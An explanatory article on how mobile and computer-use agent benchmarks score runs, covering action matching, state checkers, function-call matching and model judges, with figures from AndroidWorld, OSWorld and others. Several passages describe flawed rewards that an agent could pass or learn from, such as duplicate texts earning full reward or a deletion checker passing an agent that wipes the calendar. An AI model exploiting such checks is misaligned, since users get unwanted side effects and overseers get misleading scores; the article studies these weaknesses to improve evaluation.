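# How benchmarks score mobile and computer-use agents: completed app actions versus fulfilled user goals

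## What does a graphical-interface agent do, and what counts as success?

A graphical-interface agent is an AI system that carries out instructions on a phone or computer, such as booking a restaurant or tidying a spreadsheet, by reading the screen and tapping, clicking and typing. Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether the agent completed each one. Most of these rules check something inside an app, such as a tap, a database row or a saved file. The result is usually good evidence of whether the agent achieved the user's goal. But sometimes an agent creates the right database row without solving the user's problem, or fails the benchmark's check on a run the user would have been happy with.

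### The agent's loop

The agent works in a loop. At each step it receives a screenshot and often the accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, fields and labels on the screen, used mainly by screen readers and similar aids. A language or vision model picks an action, the software around the model performs it on the device, and the next step begins with a new screenshot.

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024) sets 116 tasks in 20 Android apps and has become the usual testbed for phone agents. Agents can tap, swipe, type and press the home and back buttons. They can also call a few functions directly, including one that sends a text message without any tapping. Rawles and colleagues built an agent called M3A to try out the benchmark. At each step, in one version of M3A, the model receives a screenshot with a numbered box around each element and replies with an action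 and its reasons. After the action takes effect, the model compares the screens from before and after and writes a short note on whether the action worked. These notes are its memory for the rest of the task. This process is slow, and M3A took an average of 3.9 minutes per task.

On a desktop the loop is the same, but the agent uses a mouse and keyboard instead of a touchscreen. The best-known desktop benchmark is *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has 369 tasks involving web browsers, office programs, files and combinations of these.

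### The parts of a benchmark task

Each task begins with an instruction in ordinary language. AndroidWorld generates its instructions from templates, which are sentences with blanks for a name, a date or a phone number, and fills the blanks at random for each run. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. It ends when the agent declares itself finished or reaches a step limit, which AndroidWorld typically sets at twice the number of steps a human annotator needed.

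Every agent has to start from the same state for their results to be comparable. AndroidWorld runs on one emulated phone model with one version of Android and fixed versions of the apps, and it resets the clock to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023 before each task so that "tomorrow" always means the same day. OSWorld uses a configuration file for each task to put the right documents and windows in place.

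After the run, a scorer decides whether the agent passed or failed. The scorer may be a checker, which is a program written for the task that applies fixed rules, or a judge, which is a language or vision model that reads the record of the run. OSWorld uses checkers. When the agent stops, the environment fetches the relevant files and settings and passes them to one of the benchmark's 134 evaluation functions. The success rate is the share of tasks that pass.

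That percentage depends partly on how the benchmark is run and scored. M3A scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% on AndroidWorld when the same task templates were filled in at random three times. OSWorld's maintainers let people drop eight Google Drive tasks that often fail to start, so some success rates are out of 369 tasks and others out of 361. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that errors arise at each of the four stages that produce a score: building the task, recording the run, scoring it and reporting the total. For example, a task can go out of date, or a log can lack the screenshot needed to tell whether the agent succeeded.

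A pass-or-fail score also leaves out most of what happened during a task. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) splits more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language-model judges to decide which ones the agent met. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% under that scheme and 83.4% on OSWorld. The two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't prove that either is wrong, but it shows how much a score depends on what is checked.

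### Four kinds of success for one text message

To explain what a benchmark's reward signal is for, Rawles and colleagues use the instruction "Send a text message to Jane confirming I'll be there." A positive reward, they write, indicates that the relevant message has been sent. For a request this simple that sounds like the end of the matter. Yet at least four different things could count as success:

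1. The agent made the expected taps: it opened the messaging app, chose Jane, typed the text and pressed send.
2. The phone's message database holds a matching message to Jane's number.
3. The right Jane got the right message, once, and nothing else changed.
4. Jane now knows that the user is coming.

Action matching scores an agent by comparing its actions with a recorded or expected sequence. This can penalize successful agents, because people and agents reach the same result by different routes. To send a text, an agent might start from the contacts app instead of the messaging app, or send it with AndroidWorld's direct function and make none of the expected taps. An agent can also make every expected tap and still fail to send the text because the phone has no signal.

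Looking in the message database is a state check, a test of stored data, files or settings after the run. The route no longer matters, which is an improvement. But the Jane instruction is hard to check this way, because it leaves open which Jane the user means and how to word the confirmation. AndroidWorld's actual template avoids both difficulties by supplying a phone number and the exact text to send. This is a sensible way to make the checker reliable, but it also removes the two places where an agent was most likely to misread the user.

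The contact list might have two Janes. The agent might send the text, fail to notice that it went through, and send it again. It might also edit Jane's contact card along the way. That edit would be a side effect, a change nobody requested, and a database search for one matching message would miss it. Catching all of these problems takes much more work than a single database query, because the scorer has to know which Jane the user meant, count the messages, and compare the rest of the phone with its state before the run.

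A scorer that reads only the device cannot determine whether Jane knows. She may have changed her number or left her phone in a drawer, and on an emulator she does not exist. It would also be odd to blame an agent for a text that she never opened, since a human assistant who sent the right text to the right person would have done the job. Still, the user made the request so that Jane would know, and the phone does show some relevant evidence, such as a notice that the message failed to send.

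An app-level check tests whether a particular action, function call or change inside an app took place, for example by matching the taps or finding the message in the database. A goal-level check tests whether the user's intended outcome was achieved without unwanted side effects. For the text to Jane, this means checking that the right Jane got the right message once and that the rest of the phone stayed as it was.

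When a scorer relies on app-level checks, its verdict can differ from the user's in two ways. One is a false rejection, a fail verdict on a run that did what the user asked. If the agent writes "Yes, see you there!" and the checker searches for the words "I'll be there", the run fails even though Jane has her answer. Dong and colleagues audited 150 fail verdicts and found that 15.3% were wrong, because of either the checker or a broken task. They describe a real case from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, in which the task concerned book recommendations among the top ten posts on a forum. The agent listed all five correctly, but the checker failed it.

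A false acceptance is a pass verdict on a run that did not do what the user asked, or did more than the user asked. For example, an agent asked to text Jane about a party might also text everyone else in the thread, and a checker that looks only for the message to Jane would pass the run. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes a hypothetical request for the shortest walking route, where a checker that examines only the waypoints would pass a driving route.

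In each of these cases, the checker can apply its rule exactly as its programmer intended and still give a verdict that doesn't match what the user wanted. Nobody can count these errors by rerunning the checker, so someone has to look at the run and judge what the user was asking for.

### Two meanings of "app-centred"

Critics often complain that benchmarks are app-centred, and they can mean either of two things by it.

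*VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way of creating benchmark tasks as bottom-up, meaning that designers choose a set of apps and then write tasks that exercise their functions. AndroidWorld's calendar template is a typical example. It names the app, Simple Calendar Pro, and then gives the date, hour, title, description and length in minutes, though few people talk to an assistant that way. *VenusBench-Mobile* instead works top-down from ten categories of task, which include vague requests, questions about what an app can do, and jobs that an incoming call interrupts. For example, a user can ask to unpack a zip file without naming the app that unpacks it.

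The critics may instead be using "app-centred" to describe what the scorer inspects, as in the Jane example. In this sense, a scorer is app-centred if it relies on app-level checks, regardless of where the task came from.

A benchmark such as VenusBench-Mobile can be app-centred in its scoring but not in its tasks. Its tasks start from users' needs, but it builds on AndroidWorld's software and, like AndroidWorld, verifies success by inspecting the state of the operating system. That may well be the right choice, since such checks are easy to repeat and give the same answer each time. But the word "user-centric" in the benchmark's title describes its tasks more than its scoring.

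A task that only exercises an app feature can also have a goal-level check. One AndroidWorld task is to create a timer for a given number of hours, minutes and seconds without starting it. A checker that confirmed that the time was right, the timer wasn't running and nothing else had changed would be a goal-level check, because the user's goal is itself a state of the clock app. The app state and the goal differ in requests like the one about Jane, where the app state is only a proxy for something else.

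Keeping the two meanings apart matters when fixing a benchmark, because more realistic tasks won't correct a checker that ignores side effects. They may make its scoring worse, since a loosely worded request has more acceptable outcomes that the checker could miss. A benchmark with better scoring can still contain tasks that no user would request.

### Why the difference matters

The best agents now pass more than 90% of AndroidWorld's tasks, compared with 80% for human testers in 2024. OSWorld-Verified is a repaired edition of OSWorld from July 2025, and *OSWorld 2.0* reports a score of 83.5% on it for Claude Opus 4.8. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the OSWorld team's own results, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent framework, a system that organises one or more models into a workflow, at 90.2%.

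In 2024 the best agents scored 30.6% on AndroidWorld and 12.24% on OSWorld. With success rates that low, a few scoring errors made little difference. They matter more now because people use the scores to rank agents with similar results. On OSWorld-Verified, for example, Claude Fable 5 leads Claude Opus 5 by 2.6 points, which is nine or ten tasks. Scoring errors could change the ranking unless they affect every agent equally, and there is no reason to expect that. A checker that accepts only one wording penalises agents that phrase things differently. Dong and colleagues add that developers who mistake a checker's error for an agent's error will spend their time repairing the wrong component.

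Scores also serve as training rewards, a use Rawles and colleagues had in mind when they designed AndroidWorld. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned a reward more likely. A wrong verdict in training therefore changes the agent's behaviour, whereas in a ranking it only misleads readers. If the reward depends only on whether a matching message exists, texting Jane twice earns as much as texting her once, so the agent isn't discouraged from sending duplicates. False rejections train the agent to avoid work that a user would have accepted.

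Anthropic's June 2026 system card, which sets out the new model's test results, reports an OSWorld-Verified score of 85.0% for Claude Mythos 5. This is the success rate on first attempts, averaged over five runs, with at most 100 steps per task on a live Ubuntu machine. Anthropic also disclosed that it had fixed a faulty zoom tool and let the model write more per turn, and that its earlier test set-up had understated a previous model's score. This careful reporting describes how well the agent performed under the benchmark's rules. A company deciding whether to give an agent access to its staff's email also needs to know how often a run that passed did something nobody wanted, which the success rate doesn't measure.

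## How are an agent's actions scored against an expected sequence or function call?

Action matching scores an agent without needing a working phone. Researchers record people carrying out tasks, save every screen and action, and later ask an agent what it would do on each saved screen. A program then compares the agent's answer with what the person did. If an agent calls an app's functions directly instead of tapping, the program compares its call with an expected one.

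### Marking one step at a time

*Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) released 715,142 recordings of people following instructions on emulated Android phones. It scores agents on this data without live runs, because an ordinary phone gives no signal when a task succeeds and watching every run is slow and error-prone. The paper describes this method as cheaper and reproducible "at the expense of accuracy".

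Suppose one recording shows a person texting Jane in five actions. The test goes like this:

1. The agent receives the instruction and the first recorded screen, often with a list of the person's earlier actions.
2. It names one action, such as a tap at a particular point.
3. The program marks that action right or wrong against the recorded one.
4. The program loads the next recorded screen, whatever the agent answered.

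So an agent that taps the wrong contact at the second step still finds Jane's conversation open at the third.

An agent's score depends on which actions count as matching. In Android in the Wild, two taps match if they are no more than 14% of the screen apart, or if both land in the same box around a button after the program enlarges the box to 240% of its size. On a phone seven centimetres wide, 14% of the width is about a centimetre, so a tap on a neighbouring button can count as correct. Two scrolls match if they run along the same axis, so scrolling up counts as correct even if the human demonstrator scrolled down.

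AndroidControl, a dataset of 15,283 demonstrations in 833 apps, has tighter rules. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) requires a tap to land inside the target element but accepts a few equivalent actions, such as pressing the phone's back button instead of the one on the screen. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) also scores agents on the dataset, by whether the tap lands inside the target, the typed text matches and the scroll goes in the recorded direction.

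### From steps to whole tasks

Step accuracy is the share of recorded steps on which the agent's action matches the recorded one. Whole-sequence accuracy is the share of tasks on which every step matches, and it is usually much lower. If an agent matches each step 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it matches all of a ten-step sequence about 60% of the time (0.95^10).

Li and colleagues use the term "weakest link effect" for the way one wrong step fails a whole task. They calculate that an agent needs 99% step accuracy to complete 95% of five-step tasks. Their best model matched 71.5% of steps when given only the overall goal. By the same calculation, it would complete about 19% of five-step tasks.

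However, the assumption that errors are independent is a poor one. In *SMAN-Bench*, a benchmark of phone tasks, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that Claude 4.5 Sonnet matched 76.2% of steps on simple tasks, which average 5.6 steps. Independent errors would give a whole-sequence accuracy of about 22%, but the model scored 39.0%. On complex tasks, which average 8.2 steps, the same calculation gives 12%, and the model again scored 39.0%. Its errors must have clustered, with several in some tasks and none in others. Neither step accuracy nor whole-sequence accuracy can be reliably calculated from the other, so a benchmark needs to report both.

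### Right actions marked wrong

Each recording shows one way to do a task, and an agent that does it another way gets no credit. *AndroidControl-Curated* (Leung, Xi and Zuo, 2025) describes a task in a cooking app, "Look for a venison goulash recipe", where the recorded action is to type the search text. An agent that taps the search bar first is marked wrong, although many people would do the same.

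These disagreements lower whole-sequence accuracy the most, because a single one fails the whole task. People who reviewed a sample of runs for Android in the Wild generally passed more of them than the automatic whole-sequence scoring did, and Rawles and colleagues treat the automatic score as a lower bound. *UItron* (2025), which tested agents on Chinese phone apps, likewise found that the same models scored higher in live runs than on recordings.

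Agents also often take detours in live runs, even when they succeed. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran eleven models on physical phones and compared each run with a map of the valid routes through the app. Of the successful runs, 51.24% contained a detour or a loop. Whole-sequence matching would fail all of these runs, including the harmless ones, though a user might find some of the detours annoying or even harmful.

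Sometimes the recorded action is wrong. In one AndroidControl task, the agent has to find literature-themed art in the Artsy app. The search results are already on the screen, yet the recorded action is to swipe left. *GUI-Libra* (2026) reports an error rate of roughly 20% in AndroidControl's action types and coordinates. For flaws of all kinds, Leung and colleagues give both 30% and over 70%, which are hard to reconcile. Android in the Wild also has poor annotations. A human check reported in *AMEX* (2024) found that they were the main reason an agent had scored badly on a sample of tasks.

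Leung and colleagues re-scored five models after making two changes. Accepting any tap inside the target element, instead of requiring the recorded point, raised the models' scores by 6.9 to 11.5 points. Correcting the instructions and labels added another 3.1 to 6.2 points. InfiGUI-R1, a small model, went from 59.0% to 70.7% without retraining.

I would not read all of that as hidden ability.

Li and colleagues had accepted any tap inside the element from the start, so the first change only restores the dataset's original rule. The second change is biased toward higher scores, because Leung and colleagues looked for wrong labels only among tasks that three leading models had all failed. They would have missed any wrong label that a model happened to match, and correcting such labels would have lowered the scores.

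### Good scores that don't carry over

The other weakness is that each new screen shows the result of a correct action, even when the agent has made a mistake. The test therefore can't measure whether the agent would notice that it had opened the wrong conversation, or know how to get back. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) compares six models' step accuracy on recordings with their success in live AndroidWorld tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct matched 56.7% of recorded steps and completed 13.0% of the live tasks, while Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking matched 54.5% of steps and completed 52.0% of the tasks. A developer choosing between these two by step accuracy would have picked the one that completed far fewer live tasks. Across all six models, step accuracy accounted for about 48% of the variation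 in live success, though six models are too few for a precise estimate.

### Recording more than one route

One fix is to list several acceptable actions for each step, as *OpenCUA* (2025) does in AgentNetBench, a set of 100 computer tasks. For example, an agent can get credit for either clicking the search bar or typing straight away, but it still sees only screens from a correct run.

Xu and colleagues go further by merging many recorded routes into a graph, in which each node is a screen and each link is an action. The agent's action determines which screen comes next. The agent can recover from a wrong action, and it passes if it reaches a suitable final screen. *ElderBench* (2026), which tests phone agents for older adults, uses a similar graph and also requires the agent to declare that it has finished.

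Scores usually rise under this scheme, but some fall. On simple tasks with the AppAgent-v1 agent framework, InternVL2-40B rose from 1.0% on single routes to 10.1% on the graph, while Qwen-VL-Max fell from 20.5% to 12.6%. A fall is plausible for a model that handles its own errors poorly.

The scoring method can also change how agents rank. With GPT-4o on the simple tasks, AppAgent-v1 scored 18.5% on single routes and Mobile-Agent-v2 scored 13.5%. On the graph, AppAgent-v1 scored 19.8% and Mobile-Agent-v2 scored 25.5%. Xu and colleagues credit Mobile-Agent-v2's review of its previous action, which helps little on single routes because every previous action there is correct.

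A graph still contains only what someone recorded. SMAN-Bench, for example, counts any search outside a prepared list of queries as invalid, even if the search is sensible.

### Matching a function call

Some assistants can act without using the screen. Android's AppFunctions and Apple's App Intents let developers declare actions that an assistant may call, such as creating a note. Each declaration names the action and lists the details it needs, called arguments. The assistant picks an action and fills in the arguments, and the app performs the action. This removes the risk of a missed tap, but as Leung and colleagues point out, an assistant can use only the actions that developers have provided.

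Google's Mobile Actions dataset tests function calling with its own catalogue of seven functions. Google's *Fine-tune FunctionGemma 270M for Mobile Actions* gives "Create a calendar event for lunch tomorrow" as a typical request. In *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling*, Rezagholizadeh and Samiee (2026) evaluated small models on the dataset's 961 test requests. They scored whether the function names matched the expected ones in order, whether the arguments matched exactly, and whether both did.

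The basic version of FunctionGemma, a Google model small enough to run on a phone, chose the right functions for 86.0% of requests but got the whole call right for 58.8%. A version that Google trained on Mobile Actions scored 99.8% and 90.3% on the same measures, so nearly all of its remaining errors were in the arguments. For calendar events, it got 89.3% of calls entirely right.

Exact matching can fail a function call over a minor difference in its arguments. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee built a second dataset of 15 functions, including phone calls and texts, and trained a model on it. The model chose the right function every time, yet scored 76.5% overall and 0% on phone calls. It kept leaving out an optional setting that the expected answer included. Some texts failed because the phone number lacked a plus sign.

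The researchers then re-scored the model with a looser rule, which doesn't penalize settings that the phone can fill in by default and lets the model add or drop other optional arguments. Its score rose to 100%. The looser rule accepts working calls that the strict rule rejects, but it can also accept a call that is useless to the user. For example, the wording of a text message is an optional argument, so a call that sent Jane a blank text would pass.

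A model can produce exactly the expected function call and still not meet the user's goal. Suppose a user says, "Put lunch with Priya in my calendar for Thursday at 12:30." The expected call creates an event with that title, date and time, and a model that produces this call gets full marks. The calendar entry is correct, but the lunch won't happen because Priya has a meeting until two, which the user could have seen in her shared calendar.

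A good human assistant would have mentioned the clash, but under exact matching, a model that looked up Priya's calendar first would fail because the expected list doesn't include that call. The scorer also never runs the call, so the score doesn't show whether the event was saved or whether Priya can come.

### What step scores are good for

Step matching can help identify which part of an agent is weak. AndroidControl includes a written instruction for each step, such as "set the hours to 6", as well as the overall goal. Li and colleagues' best model matched 86.6% of steps when it had the step instruction and 71.5% when it had only the goal. The 15-point gap suggests that the model often struggled to decide what to do next, even when it could have carried out the step.

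Recordings show every agent the same screens, which makes agents easier to compare than in live runs, where two agents soon end up on different screens. Testing on recordings also avoids having to start an emulator or wait several minutes per task. The results can give some indication of live performance. *OpenCUA* found that models with higher step accuracy on AgentNetBench, which allows several acceptable actions per step, also tended to complete more live tasks. A developer who changes how an agent reads the screen can use recordings to check whether it now finds more of the right buttons, and run the slower live tests only on the versions that do.

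## How does a program check the state an agent leaves behind?

A state check inspects what the agent's actions changed. It requires a live device, a known starting state and a program written for the task, so it takes more work than marking recorded steps. Unlike a recording, it can establish the resulting state of the device, such as whether an event is now in the calendar.

### One text message from start to finish

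In one AndroidWorld task template, the agent must send a given message to a given phone number in Simple SMS Messenger. The benchmark picks the number and message at random and passes them to both the template and the checker, so one short program can score every version of the task. The benchmark empties the phone's message database before the run because a text left over from an earlier run could otherwise count as a success.

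When the agent stops, the checker connects to the phone through the Android Debug Bridge, a developers' tool that gives a computer access to a phone's files, databases and settings. It searches the message database for a text with the right number and wording, and returns 1 if it finds a match and 0 if it doesn't. The benchmark then empties the database again.

That database belongs to Android's telephony service, not Simple SMS Messenger, so the checker should find the message whichever app sent it. The check doesn't enforce the instruction's choice of app, but few users would mind if the agent used another.

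Rawles and colleagues list the checking method for each of their 116 tasks. 51 checkers query a database and 25 inspect files, with one doing both. Seven read the screen. Most of the rest look up a system setting or compare the agent's answer to a question with the correct one.

### Signals from inside the app

AndroidWorld runs on top of an older platform, *AndroidEnv* (Toyama, Hamel and colleagues, 2021), which obtained its reward signals differently. AndroidEnv was built to train agents on an emulated phone and offered over 100 tasks in roughly 30 apps, many of them games. Android has no built-in reward, so each task had to define one. One option was for the app to log a message whenever the agent did something worth rewarding.

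Toyama and colleagues describe a task that rewards the agent and ends as soon as it has set an alarm. To detect this through logging, a developer would add a line to the clock app's source code that writes a message when someone saves an alarm, rebuild the app, and have AndroidEnv watch for that message. This is easy in a game, which already keeps score, but much less practical in ordinary apps because, as Rawles and colleagues point out, it requires access to the source code and new logging statements for each task. AndroidEnv could also take signals from Android's accessibility service, which needs no change to the app.

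A log message records that something happened, whereas a state check finds what is left at the end. If an agent sets an alarm and then deletes it by mistake, the agent has already earned the reward under a log-based check, but a state check finds no alarm and fails the agent, as the user would. However, a program that looks only at the final state cannot detect an event that leaves nothing behind, such as a song that played and finished.

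### What the checkers look for

AndroidWorld's calendar checker searches the app's database for an event with the requested details. Many Android apps keep such records in SQLite, a type of small database stored as a file on the phone, so Rawles and colleagues could reuse much of their code across apps.

The checker for the timer task reads the list of elements on the screen and looks for the right hours, minutes and seconds, because reading stored data is impractical. The result therefore depends on which screen the agent leaves open. If the agent enters the time correctly but then returns to the home screen, the checker cannot find the timer. Another task requires the agent to fill in a new contact without saving it, and its checker has the same weakness because the draft exists only on the screen.

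A test that only looks for a matching event would miss an extra event the agent left at the wrong hour, as with the duplicate text to Jane. The checker for playlists in VLC, a media player, is stricter. It fetches the whole playlist and requires it to match the requested files in the requested order, so the agent fails if it adds one extra video.

For deletion tasks, the benchmark adds decoys, such as calendar events that the agent should leave alone. These help the scoring only if the checker confirms that they are still there. The paper's shorthand for the calendar checker includes only a test that the target events are gone. A program that ran only that test would pass an agent that had deleted every event in the calendar.

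In 25 of the tasks, the user asks a question and nothing on the phone should change. One such question is which events fall on a certain date. The benchmark works out the answer from the data it put on the phone, and it keeps its random filler events off that date so they can't change the answer. The instruction also specifies titles only, separated by commas, which makes the reply easy to compare with the expected text, though few people would put such a request to an assistant.

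### Half marks for half a task

Another task tells the agent to create a note in Markor, a note-taking app, and send its full text to a phone number. The checker makes two tests. It looks for a file with the right name and content, and it looks for a message with that text to that number. Each test is worth 1, and the score is the sum divided by two:

score = (note exists + message exists) / 2

An agent earns 0.5 if it writes the note but never sends it, or if it sends the text but never saves the note.

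Each agent has done half of what the instruction says, but that may not be half of what the user wanted. If the note is a shopping list for someone already at the shop, sending the text without creating the note achieves nearly everything the user wanted, while creating the note without sending it achieves almost nothing. The average misses this difference because it weights each app-level check equally. Rawles and colleagues offer partial scores mainly to help improve agents, since an agent that never finishes a long task can still show progress on part of it.

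The reported success rate also includes half marks, as the published figures show. Rawles and colleagues report 30.6% for their best agent on 116 tasks. That matches a total of 35.5, whereas 35 passes would give 30.2% and 36 would give 31.0%. Two of their other results, 25.4% and 22.8%, match totals of 29.5 and 26.5. The "success rate" is therefore an average score, and it slightly overstates the share of tasks that the agent finished in full. Each half mark adds only 0.43 percentage points, but that could decide the order of two agents with nearly equal scores.

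### Fetching and comparing on a desktop

*OSWorld* checks the final state with two kinds of function, getters and evaluators. A getter fetches something from the virtual machine, such as a spreadsheet, the browser's cookies or the text in a window. An evaluator then compares it with an expected result or tests it for a particular property. Each task's configuration file names the functions to use, so the developers could combine existing ones and write new ones where necessary.

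*OSWorld Task Examples Explanation* shows the configuration for a task in which the agent saves an open web page, a blog post, as a PDF on the desktop. The check has three parts:

1. A getter fetches the PDF from a fixed location on the virtual machine's desktop.
2. Another getter makes a new PDF from the same web address.
3. An evaluator called `compare_pdfs` compares the two files.

Making the reference copy at the time of the check is a sensible precaution. If the blog's author edits the post, the agent's PDF and the reference should both contain the edit. A stored reference would be out of date, and the check would fail correct work.

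The fixed location is more of a problem because it includes the file's full name, which comes from the page title. If an agent saved a perfect PDF under a shorter name, the getter would not find it. Failing that agent is fair only if the instruction specified the name, because otherwise the checker requires something the user didn't ask for.

In some tasks, the environment also saves open files or reopens an app after the run and before the check. This clean-up step makes the agent's work easier to retrieve, but it also lets an agent pass if it edits a document correctly but doesn't save it. A real user would have to notice that the document was unsaved before closing it.

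Reading an app's data can take considerable effort. For LibreOffice, the checkers can open the document and compare it with a reference copy or inspect a single property, such as the page style. For the code editor VS Code, the OSWorld team wrote an extension, installed on the virtual machine, that reports the editor's internal settings. For the email program Thunderbird, the team used a reverse-engineering tool to decrypt stored account details. For email-writing tasks, the checker reads the composing window before the message is sent.

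OSWorld scores 30 of its 369 tasks by whether the agent declares them impossible, rather than by the state of the machine. These tasks can't be done, usually because they ask for a feature that the software has dropped or never had. Recognising this is useful, but an agent that immediately gave up on every task would score 8.1%, more than Claude 3 Opus achieved in any of the original tests.

OSWorld also gives partial scores and averages them into its success rate. An agent using Mixtral-8x7B scored 0.09% on the 101 tasks that involve several apps. One full pass would have raised the average by 0.99 percentage points, so the agent's partial scores must have added up to about a tenth of a pass. The benchmark's best result in 2024, 12.24%, also doesn't correspond to a whole number of passes out of 369 tasks.

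### What improves when only the result counts

The main advantage of checking the final state is that any route to the right result passes, including shortcuts the task's author didn't know about. But this makes it harder to tell which skill a benchmark measures. The research group Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld and found differences in scores hard to interpret, partly because they could come from skill with the terminal and Python instead of the graphical interface. That distinction matters to a developer trying to improve the agent's clicking, though probably not to a user who wants a folder tidied.

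In a few AndroidWorld tasks, the setting is already correct and the agent only has to confirm it. If Bluetooth is already off, for example, it will be off at the end whether the agent checked the settings or did nothing.

A program always gives the same final state the same verdict, but the success rate can still change between runs because the agent may behave differently. When Rawles and colleagues ran their agent 20 times on each of several tasks, its success varied even when the task details stayed the same. The scorer added no variation, which makes it easier to trace a change in the score to the agent.

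The checks also keep working when an app's appearance changes, since a redesigned calendar can still store its events in the same way. A program that looks for a file works as well for a drawing as for a sound recording. But the checks take work up front. In OSWorld, writing and testing the check for a single task took a graduate student about two hours.

### What the checker's author has to get right

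A state check is reliable only if its author foresaw every end state the user would accept, which is difficult even for careful people. When two software engineers attempted AndroidWorld's tasks to provide the human score of 80%, some of their failures were as minor as a wrong file extension. A wrong extension may stop another program from opening the file, but it probably doesn't matter for a note that the user will only read on the phone.

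Both teams tried to catch such problems before release. Six volunteers helped Rawles and colleagues find and fix more than 30 bugs. Two people other than its writer attempted each OSWorld task, and the team spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks. Dong and colleagues still found that the checker had rejected a valid alternative solution in eight of the 57 failed OSWorld runs they audited. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced the repaired edition.

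Whoever writes the checker also has to choose conditions that together amount to the user's goal. One AndroidWorld task tells the agent to turn on Wi-Fi and open an app, and its checker tests whether Wi-Fi is enabled and the app has launched. Both can be true when the phone hasn't joined a Wi-Fi network. The agent has then followed the instruction, but a person who makes this request usually wants to use the app online. To cover that, the checker would also have to test the connection.

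Unwanted changes are harder to check for, because the program's author would have to list everything that should stay the same. The OSWorld team found no efficient way to detect an agent's side effects.

Finally, the checker needs access to an app's data, which limits the apps a benchmark can include. Rawles and colleagues chose apps that need no login and store their data on the phone. They took the open-source ones from a public catalogue so that they could keep the versions fixed. They would have liked to test more fashionable apps, though they argue that open-source apps are often harder for agents because their interfaces are less polished.

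The selection leaves out much of what people do on their phones. When an agent orders a taxi, the record needed to check the order is on the taxi company's server. A benchmark can avoid this problem by using a service whose records it can query, as WorkArena does with the business software ServiceNow. A taxi company is unlikely to open its database to a benchmark, which leaves only what appeared on the screen as evidence.

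## How does a model judge a whole run?

A program with fixed rules is poorly suited to judging a record of a commercial app's screens, because prices, layouts and pop-ups change from day to day. Many benchmarks therefore use a model instead.

Some requirements also can't be checked from the final state. *ProBench* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Buy the cheapest wireless mouse". One agent sorts the results by price and takes the first mouse, while another picks a mouse at random. Both runs end on a purchase page for a wireless mouse, and that page doesn't show whether a cheaper one was for sale.

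### From recording to verdict

Most judges follow roughly the same procedure:

1. The benchmark saves a screenshot and the agent's action at every step, and sometimes the accessibility tree and the agent's written reasoning.
2. Software selects or summarises part of the record if the run is long.
3. The judge receives the instruction, the record and some criteria for success.
4. It sets out the evidence and returns a pass or a fail.

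Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, built a simple judge for phone runs that uses a single prompt. The model receives up to 48 screenshots, spread evenly over the run, with the action taken at each step. They instruct it to judge the outcome rather than the route, and not to penalize mistakes that the agent corrected. A task also counts as done if the agent finished it partway through and didn't undo it later. The model returns a verdict, a confidence level and a reason of one or two sentences.

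The rule about finishing the task partway through a run matters because judges tend to rely on the last screenshot. In one run, the agent created the folder the user had asked for and then moved to another screen. Nearly every judge marked the run as a failure because the folder was no longer in view.

More screenshots don't always help. At about the same cost, the simple judge was right on 91.2% of runs when given 16 fairly sharp screenshots and on 86.6% when given up to 192 blurry ones.

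### Precision, recall and F1

To test a judge, researchers ask people to label a set of runs and compare the judge's verdicts with those labels. The rate of agreement can mislead when most runs fail, because a judge that failed every run would still agree with people most of the time. Precision and recall separate the two kinds of error. Precision is the share of runs the judge passed that people also passed, and the rest are false acceptances. Recall is the share of runs people passed that the judge also passed, and the rest are false rejections.

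Suppose people pass 50 runs out of 100, and a judge passes 45 of those and 15 others. Its precision is 45/60, or 75%, and its recall is 45/50, or 90%. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This judge's F1 is about 82%. A judge with 90% precision and 75% recall would have the same F1 but would reject more good work and accept less bad work.

*SPA-BENCH* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2024) has 340 tasks in English and Chinese phone apps. For a task in one app, a program first searches the screenshots for text that should appear at the end of a successful run, and discards runs without it. A model then judges the rest. Measured against human verdicts, the benchmark's judges had an F1 score of 92.6% for English tasks and 88.4% for Chinese ones, an average of 90.5%.

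When a task involves several apps, a model divides it into subtasks by app and a person reviews the division. The judge splits the run the same way and checks the subtasks in order, stopping at the first failure. F1 was lower on these tasks, at 84.5%. An agent that reached the right result by visiting the apps in a different order could still fail.

### Criteria for parts of a task

A3, the Android Agent Arena, divides tasks more finely. As Wang and colleagues describe it, a model lists a task's essential states, the conditions that a successful run must meet at some point. For the mouse task, these might be a page of wireless mice, evidence of which one is cheapest, and that mouse in the basket. The judge checks a few neighbouring screenshots at a time for each state, and the run passes only if the judge finds them all.

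Requiring the judge to recognise every essential state makes it strict. If a task has four such states and the judge recognises each one 90% of the time, it will pass only about 66% of good runs (0.9^4, assuming independent errors). When Wang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5-mini, precision was 92.3% but recall was only 63.8%. Yang and colleagues point out that the method depends on how well the model divides the task. Zhang and colleagues object to milestones in general because a clean run and one that loops between two milestones get the same result.

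ProBench describes what the agent did between the milestones in one of two ways. After each tap, either a program finds the button in the accessibility tree and records its label, or a model compares the screens before and after the tap and describes the change. The judge reads these descriptions along with the final screenshot. When the final screen was enough to judge the task, 96.0% of verdicts were correct. When the process mattered, 94.1% were correct with the model's descriptions and 89.7% with the button labels. The benchmark's main results use the less accurate method, the button labels.

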